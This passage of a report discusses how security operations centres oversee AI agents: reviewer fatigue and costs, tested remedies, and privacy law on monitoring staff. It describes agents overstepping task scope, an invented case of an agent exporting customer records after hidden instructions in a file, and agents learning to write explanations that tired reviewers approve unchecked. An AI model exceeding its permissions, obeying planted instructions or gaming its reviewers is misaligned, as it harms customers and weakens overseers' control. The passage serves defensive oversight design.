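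The survey is also weak evidence that alerts cause the burnout. When asked for their biggest daily challenge, 13.9% of analysts chose a lack of staff, while "too many alerts" came fifth with 7.3%. More analysts complained about alerts when asked about their frustrations, with 36.8% naming high rates of false positives. But 69% said they were very satisfied with their jobs.

Tines surveyed 900 security professionals in the United States and Europe for its *Voice of the SOC 2023 Report* (2023), and 63% reported some burnout. The figure in its first survey was 71%, but the drop doesn't establish that burnout fell, because Tines used a different research company for the second survey and included more countries and smaller firms.

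In the first survey, 54.1% of analysts said their employer judged them by the average time they took to investigate, and 43.8% by the number of alerts. Measures like these reward closing cases quickly and give people little reason to spend an extra five minutes looking for a silent defect.

### What human oversight costs

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight makes up 70–75% of an agent's variable costs, the figure Pan quoted in The Business Times. The estimate excludes fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent.

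McKinsey gives no sample, method or range of banks for the estimate, and it doesn't say how many errors the reviewers found. It names no outside funder. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI and draws on that work in the article. The estimate is best read as an illustration of one kind of task. McKinsey notes that token costs can be much higher for work such as writing code.

If the estimate is roughly right, the financial pressure to cut oversight can be strong. Halving the cost of human oversight would reduce the variable cost by about 36%, while halving the cost of tokens, the other main item, would reduce it by about 11%. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that McKinsey later suggested reviewing samples instead of every output, but warned that in regulated banking this is a decision about risk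 and compliance as well as efficiency.

Human review is still the usual way to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. For both to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how many reviewers an organisation will need.

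### The case that oversight wears people out

Mitchell and colleagues argue in a position paper published in August 2026 that current agents make good oversight harder to sustain. Users have to pursue their own goals while also approving actions, following a fast stream of output and anticipating harm. In their view, users also lose the skills and awareness that oversight requires as they hand over more of the work.

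The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Tired people may approve confident, easily skimmed explanations without checking them. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write more explanations like these, which would make careful review even less likely. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

Its remedies fall into six groups, which could apply to responders as follows.

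| Group | Example in an operations centre |
|---|---|
| Friction | A responder records a first judgement before seeing the investigating agent's verdict |
| Decision design | Software handles routine checks, and people review related actions together |
| Monitoring of the reviewers | The centre plants known errors and looks for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same |
| Training and practice | Responders regularly do the underlying work without AI |
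| Workload and scheduling | Staff take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks and share long cases |
| Role design | Reviewers have relevant expertise and gain nothing from approving an action |

Mitchell and colleagues propose these remedies without testing them. They acknowledge that monitoring the reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that earlier research suggests people may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

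A centre could keep the workload manageable by showing people only the cases that need them. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend heavier monitoring for an agent that runs compliance checks on loans than for one that summarises meeting notes. They point out that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more computationally demanding one on whatever the first check flagged. People at Anthropic review only a small number of cases each week, which suggests that the same approach can also limit human work.

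This reply is convincing about volume, and Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks that save human attention for decisions that need judgement. But it doesn't answer Bainbridge's objection, because better triage makes the remaining cases rarer and harder, so responders get less practice. A team that receives seven cases a day may have time to read each one carefully but still see too few real emergencies to become good at handling them.

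When AI does the triage, people are also tempted to accept its conclusions. SANS (2026), a security training organisation, surveyed security operations centres and found that 79% used AI tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. A summary of the survey on the website of Elastic, a security software company, warns about analysts who trust confident, well-formatted AI output without checking it. A responder who reads only the investigating agent's summary is likewise relying on output they haven't checked.

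### Remedies that researchers have tested

Clearer displays can save time without improving judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of Magentic-UI, an interface for supervising a web-browsing agent. In the first, people used the existing display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries. On one task, working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

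The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the old display. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough. AgentGUI also made people faster, but these results are still a reason for caution about it, because faster answers don't guarantee better decisions about alerts.

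People who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An investigating agent's well-organised account could mislead a responder in the same way, so the responder should check at least part of it against telemetry.

An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some indirect support for planting test alerts. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These small numbers leave a lot of room for chance, and overall the participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the pattern is real, a reminder that agents make mistakes wears off quickly, so an occasional planted alert would do little to keep people attentive.

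The effects of feedback on results may last longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They also had more practice by then, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. A centre could provide both by planting alerts and telling responders soon afterwards which ones were planted and what they had missed.

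Planted alerts are better for evaluating working conditions than for evaluating individual people. A responder who catches 80% of them on average would usually catch between 13 and 19 out of 20, so a month with one planted alert per shift gives little information about that person. A centre could pool results from the whole team to compare the start and end of shifts, or busy and quiet days.

The same method could test rotation and breaks, which none of these experiments on agent oversight examined. Both are worth trying because refusals fell after fifty prompts. A centre could move half its responders to other work after two hours, keep the rest on alerts, and compare how many planted cases each group catches later in the shift.

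Reducing the number of interruptions is easier to test. Anthropic found that a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%, because the agent could run freely within fixed limits. This shows that containment can save people work, but not whether they read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Where older control-room results may not apply

Operators of a power station can spend years learning how one plant behaves, but agents change much faster. An organisation may replace their model overnight, and some agents carry memories from one session to the next. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argue that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents weaken an operator's understanding of the system and leave less time to intervene. They base this on a review of 240 testing practices, not on experiments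 with operators.

Fan-out is also harder to apply to agents than to the robots it was designed for. The formula assumes similar machines that work independently, but an organisation's agents do very different jobs and may share credentials and files and make the same mistakes. A responder who can handle twelve similar coding agents may manage far fewer if each alert concerns a different department.

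The older research may be too pessimistic in one respect. A pilot has to fly the aircraft when its automation fails, but a responder can usually pause an agent while someone investigates, so they don't need to be able to take over its job immediately. They still need to know enough to recognise when to pause it. Where a service can't safely stop, as with a bank's fraud checks, someone has to keep it running, and the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge matters as much as it did in 1983.

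## Watching systems without scrutinising individual staff

A centre that plants test alerts is already observing its own responders. It also holds records about everyone who uses agents, because almost every trajectory begins with an employee's instructions.

### Four tests

Watching a system and scrutinising a member of staff can involve the same logs. Four tests separate them.

| Test | Watching the system | Scrutinising a person |
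|---|---|---|
| What the centre judges | Whether an agent kept to its boundaries | Whether someone worked hard, well or honestly |
| Purpose | To stop harm and repair a boundary, tool or permission | To appraise, discipline or dismiss |
| Data | The agent's actions, telemetry, and as much of the request as the task requires | A named person's messages, hours, output or habits |
| Consequence for the person | A question about what the task needed, or a changed permission | An effect on pay, promotion or employment |

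The tests apply to each use of the data, not to the software. A chart of blocked actions per agent passes all four, but it fails them all if a manager sorts it by the engineer who started each agent and brings it to an appraisal.

An organisation may have good reason to investigate a person, for example over suspected theft, but such an investigation needs its own rules and staff.

### Why the line blurs

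Many agents act through an employee's login, and banks are already studying how to tell the two apart.

Trajectories also contain whatever people type. An engineer who asks an agent to finish a report because of a hospital appointment has put health information into the centre's records. *Employment practices and data protection* (2023), from the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes a similar problem with email. In its example, a bank that wants to monitor all its email for fraud needs an additional legal justification because it may pick up messages to union representatives or occupational health staff.

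A centre can't solve this by hiding the request from its monitors. Caldwell and colleagues found that monitors miss almost every breach of task scope when they can't see the request. Monitors therefore need to see what someone asked for, but rarely who asked.

Even usage figures can contain information about individual staff. OpenAI's figure for its median researcher's daily model usage was about the company's reliance on agents, not staff performance. But calculating that median requires a figure for each researcher, and a manager could use those figures to rank the researchers.

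### An export of customer records

In an invented example, an agent at a retailer sends 40,000 customer records to an outside storage service at 16:20. A monitoring agent raises an alert two minutes later. The retailer's agent may have overreached, an outsider may have manipulated it, or an employee may have ordered the export.

In each case, the responder first pauses the run, suspends the agent's credential and asks the storage service to lock the file, none of which requires the employee's name.

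An investigating agent then reads the trajectory, which identifies the employee only as User 318. Each explanation would leave different traces.

| Explanation | The request | What the agent read | The export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Asks for a report on lost customers | Nothing about sending data out | The agent chose the service itself, perhaps because the file was too big for the internal one |
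| Outside manipulation | Asks for the same report | A file with hidden instructions to send the records to this address | Follows soon after the agent opened the file |
| Employee's order | Names the records and the outside address | Nothing relevant | The agent did as it was told |

These traces can mislead. Someone with a stolen password could have typed the order, so the centre should check the location and device User 318 logged in from. A dishonest employee could also hide the instructions in a shared file to make the export look like an outsider's attack. The file's edit history would show which account added them.

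An order may also be proper. The retailer might have hired an outside company to send a mailing, and the boundary owner for customer data can check for a contract without learning who made the request.

Suppose the agent had read a supplier's spreadsheet that contained hidden instructions, and the file's history suggested that they came from the supplier. The centre could treat this as an outside attack and keep User 318's name masked. The employee would still need a warning about the supplier's other files, but software could send it without revealing the employee's identity to the responder.

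If the request called for the export and the boundary owner knows of no reason for it, the responder passes the case to a small investigation team outside the centre, which can reveal the employee's name. The team receives this trajectory and the related logs, but not the employee's other sessions. It asks the employee for an explanation before reaching a conclusion.

The order of these steps greatly affects how many people come under suspicion. Suppose the retailer has 100 such alerts a year, five involve an employee's order, and four of those five have a good explanation. Showing names from the start would expose up to 100 employees to the responders, compared with one if names were revealed only after the boundary owner's check.

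### Design choices and what they cost

The costs below come from design reasoning, not measurement.

| Choice | How it works | Cost in detection speed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent identities | Each agent has its own credential, linked to the person who started it | None once in place; investigations get faster |
| Masked user names | Monitors and responders see a code until a defined stage | None for automated checks; seconds to an hour when a responder needs to reach the user |
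| Separate channel for staff investigations | Another team handles suspected misconduct | None for stopping the agent; hours or days for establishing what the person did |
| Ban on productivity scoring | Nobody may use the centre's data to rate staff | None |
| Limited retention | Records expire on a fixed schedule | None for live alerts; later searches may miss old cases |
| Logged access by responders | Each viewing of a trajectory records who looked and why | A few seconds per case |
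| Notice to staff | People know what the centre records and who can see it | None directly, though a dishonest employee may take more care |

Giving agents their own identities is the easiest measure to justify because it helps both security and privacy. If an agent has its own credential, a responder can suspend that credential without locking an employee out, and nobody mistakes the agent's actions for the employee's.

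Masking replaces each person's account name with a code, which a program can compute from the name and a secret key. If the code stays the same, a monitor can link a person's sessions and notice someone who has an agent copy a few records every day for a month. But a responder who recognises the person from one session can then recognise them in all the others. Changing the code daily prevents this, though it also hides the slow theft.

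A stable code is probably the better choice if responders see only the sessions relevant to an alert. But it protects staff only weakly in a small team, where everyone may know who handles the Hungarian payroll. Masked records also remain personal data for an organisation that holds the key, so data-protection law still applies to them.

The slowest part of masking is likely to be getting approval to reveal a name. If a second person must approve and is asleep, the responder may lose an hour. While harm is continuing, the responder could instead enter a reason and reveal the name immediately, and an independent reviewer could check the decision the next day. This removes most of the delay, but the reviewer finds any misuse only afterwards.

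Deleting records after a set period can destroy evidence. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, and might not have been able to find it if it had deleted every transcript after six months. A centre could delete the link between codes and names after 90 days and keep the agents' records for longer. It would also need software to remove names and personal details from the text of those records, and the software would miss some.

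### Bărbulescu and messages at work

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights decided *Bărbulescu v. Romania* in September 2017. A private company had told an employee to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment, and he had signed a copy of the rules. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for just over a week, then presented him with a 45-page transcript of conversations with his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him.

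The Court found, by eleven votes to six, that Romania had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence, because its courts had failed to protect the employee. The Court accepted that employers may monitor staff, but held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero".

It lists six factors that national courts should consider:

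- whether the employee received clear notice in advance
- how far the monitoring went and how many people saw the results
- whether the employer had legitimate reasons
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what the monitoring led to for the employee, and whether the employer used the results for the stated aim
- whether there were adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice

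The second factor distinguishes the flow of communications from their content, and the Court requires stronger reasons for reading content. In an operations centre, most network telemetry is flow, while a trajectory is content. This supports checking telemetry first where it can resolve the question, although many breaches of task scope are visible only in the trajectory.

The reasons for monitoring also have to be real. A Romanian court had cited the risks of damage to computer systems and loss of trade secrets, but the European Court of Human Rights called these risks theoretical because nobody suggested that the employee had caused them. An operations centre can point to actual incidents in which agents exceeded their permissions. Those incidents justify reading what an agent did and why, but not searching everyone's requests for private conversations.

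### Purpose and proportion in UK guidance

The ICO says employers must by law define a purpose for monitoring and collect no more information than that purpose requires. As good practice, they should not monitor people "just in case". They may change the purpose only if the new one is compatible with the old one, they obtain consent, or the law gives them a clear obligation or function.

One of its examples involves data much like an operations centre's. An employer that records office network connections to check whether it has enough desks should not reuse those records to manage performance without a new lawful basis and an assessment of whether the new use is necessary and proportionate. The ICO calls the gradual spread of data to wider uses "function creep". On this reasoning, an organisation that collected agent logs for security can't start using them in appraisals without taking the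 same steps.

A centre can rarely rely on consent to justify monitoring its staff, because they may feel unable to refuse their employer. It would more likely rely on its legitimate interests, which it has to weigh against those of its staff. Staff can then object on grounds specific to their situation, and the centre has to show compelling reasons to continue.

Under the guidance, employers must also tell staff about monitoring and set a retention schedule. They should restrict access to trained people who need it, consult staff or their representatives, and let people challenge the results. If the monitoring is likely to create high risk, such as performance management that could cost someone money, they must assess its impact in advance.

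Secret monitoring is justified only in exceptional cases, such as a suspected crime where a warning would spoil the investigation. Senior management should authorise it for a narrow target and a limited time. A centre can therefore give staff general notice that it monitors agents and still keep a particular investigation secret from the suspect.

The ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* page now says that all the data-protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are in force. The 2023 passages on automated decisions predate that Act, so an employer whose software makes decisions about staff needs to check the newer law.

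### Which AI Act duties apply now

Most of the EU AI Act's duties for employment systems don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 4: take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI | Applies, in this milder wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Article 5: do not use AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
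| Article 14: design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26: assign competent human overseers, keep logs for at least six months, and inform workers and their representatives | Applies from 2 December 2027 to organisations that use high-risk systems |

The change also benefits employers with older systems. The high-risk rules will cover a system in use before that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. An employer that installs a monitoring system in 2027 may therefore avoid these duties for years, although data-protection law still applies.

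Whether a centre's monitor counts as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. The Act's list, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work. Examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page help to locate the line:

- A courier firm's AI tracks parcels and tells the employee in charge when one leaves its expected route. This falls outside the category, because any monitoring of staff is incidental.
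- A law firm's AI scores lawyers on matters such as billing hours and replies to emails, then uses the scores to allocate work. This falls inside it.

A monitor that tells a responder when an agent leaves its task resembles the parcel system, whereas one that scores engineers by how often their agents stray resembles the law firm's. According to Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI implications for the workplace*, a system that profiles workers also can't use the exemption for listed systems that pose little risk. An employer could therefore move its monitor into the high-risk category by adding engineers' scores to a dashboard.

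If a monitor is high-risk, the employer must notify staff before starting to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the people overseeing it to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, so it doesn't justify keeping every employee's requests for six months.

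*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. It also finds the Act's oversight rules poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. So even after December 2027, the Act won't require human oversight of every worker agent an organisation runs.

The ban on inferring emotions already matters, especially in contact centres. Its wording, given in Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), covers selling a system for this purpose as well as using one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. Software that infers a representative's mood from their voice therefore clearly risks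 breaching the ban. Guessing an engineer's mood from the words of a request probably falls outside the definition, but a centre has no need to do this.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that the ban is narrower than the definition. *EU AI Act Explainer Pt 4 AI at Work* (2025), from the advocacy group CDT, criticises Commission guidelines that narrow the ban further by exempting emotion recognition for personal training if the results are kept from human resources and can't affect the person's job. CDT argues that the Act's text contains no such exemption. The exemption also depends on the employer keeping the data separate for as long as the data exists.

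National rules may be stricter. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act still lets member states keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, and encourage collective agreements that do so.

### The American contrast

US law relies more on notice and consent. The federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages but allows it with one party's consent, which employers often obtain through a computer-use policy. The ICO would doubt that employees gave such consent freely.

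New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement. The law exempts processes that manage the type or volume of email or internet traffic, don't target an individual, and serve only to maintain or protect the system. This exemption roughly separates monitoring systems from monitoring staff, though a monitor that reads an employee's full request may go beyond managing traffic.

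Connecticut and Delaware also require notice. California's consumer privacy law, which has fully covered employees' data since 2023, goes further by requiring the employers it covers to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. A company with staff in several states and in Europe may find it simpler to design one centre to meet the strictest rules.

### What monitoring does to people

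In 2022, Ravid and colleagues published a meta-analysis in *Personnel Psychology* of electronic performance monitoring, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with higher stress, whatever form it took. People had more positive attitudes where employers monitored openly and less invasively.

The average effects appear to be small. Another 2022 meta-analysis, by Siegel and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and −0.01 between monitoring and performance. A correlation of 0.11 accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress, though the effects in particular workplaces can be much stronger than the average.

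These studies examined monitoring aimed at people, so they provide little evidence about how engineers feel when a centre watches an agent and masks the engineer's name. They are more useful as a warning that an employer that starts using agent logs to score staff performance can expect some additional stress and, on average, no improvement in the work.

ITPro's *Surge in workplace monitoring prompts new ICO guidelines on employee privacy* reports a 2023 survey of the public for the ICO, in which 70% said they would find monitoring at work intrusive and 19% believed an employer had monitored them. The survey didn't cover AI agents.

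Staff distrust could make the centre less effective. OpenAI checked its first monitor against incidents that employees had reported, and staff who expect blame may report fewer incidents. They may also move their work to an unlisted agent on a laptop, which would lower coverage. Strict limits on how managers use the data may therefore improve detection as well as privacy, although none of these studies tested this.

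### The argument for one view, and the fear of drift

Some security teams want to monitor people and agents together because an insider can act through an agent. An employee without permission to export customer records could ask an agent with that permission to do it. The employee's access log would show only a request to an internal tool, and the agent's log might show an apparently authorised task, so someone would have to connect the two logs to detect the theft.

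Honest mistakes can also involve both an agent and an employee. In the Meta incident, an employee followed an agent's advice, and neither one's record alone would have explained the whole event. Cresta's product already shows both on one screen, though for customer service rather than insider risk.

The mechanism is plausible, but the incidents described so far offer little evidence of how often insiders use it. None of them involved an employee deliberately using an agent to steal data. Companies have reasons to keep such cases quiet, so their absence from public reports doesn't mean they are rare.

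Labour and privacy advocates fear that data collected for safety will end up in performance management. There is commercial interest in combining this kind of data. Josh Bersin Company, a human resources consultancy, predicts in *HR 2030* (2026) that agents will analyse emails, meetings and workflows to learn how people work and where they contribute most. An operations centre's trajectories would be an obvious addition. The company has a business interest in the subject, and its forecast isn't evidence that any centre has handed over its logs.

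Software can give security teams much of what they need without giving anyone a permanent view of named staff. It can link an agent's actions to a person's other activity through the same masked code, and raise an alert only when the combination looks dangerous. The investigation team then reveals the name. This is slower than a screen that shows everything, but the agent can be paused while the team decides.

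Advocates could still object that the employer holds the key and can rewrite the policy. An agreement with staff representatives would make that harder, as would giving an independent reviewer the power to refuse new uses of the data. The centre could also tell staff every quarter how many names it revealed and how many of those cases led to a finding of misconduct. If it revealed more names without finding more misconduct, staff would have an early sign that the centre had begun to watch them.
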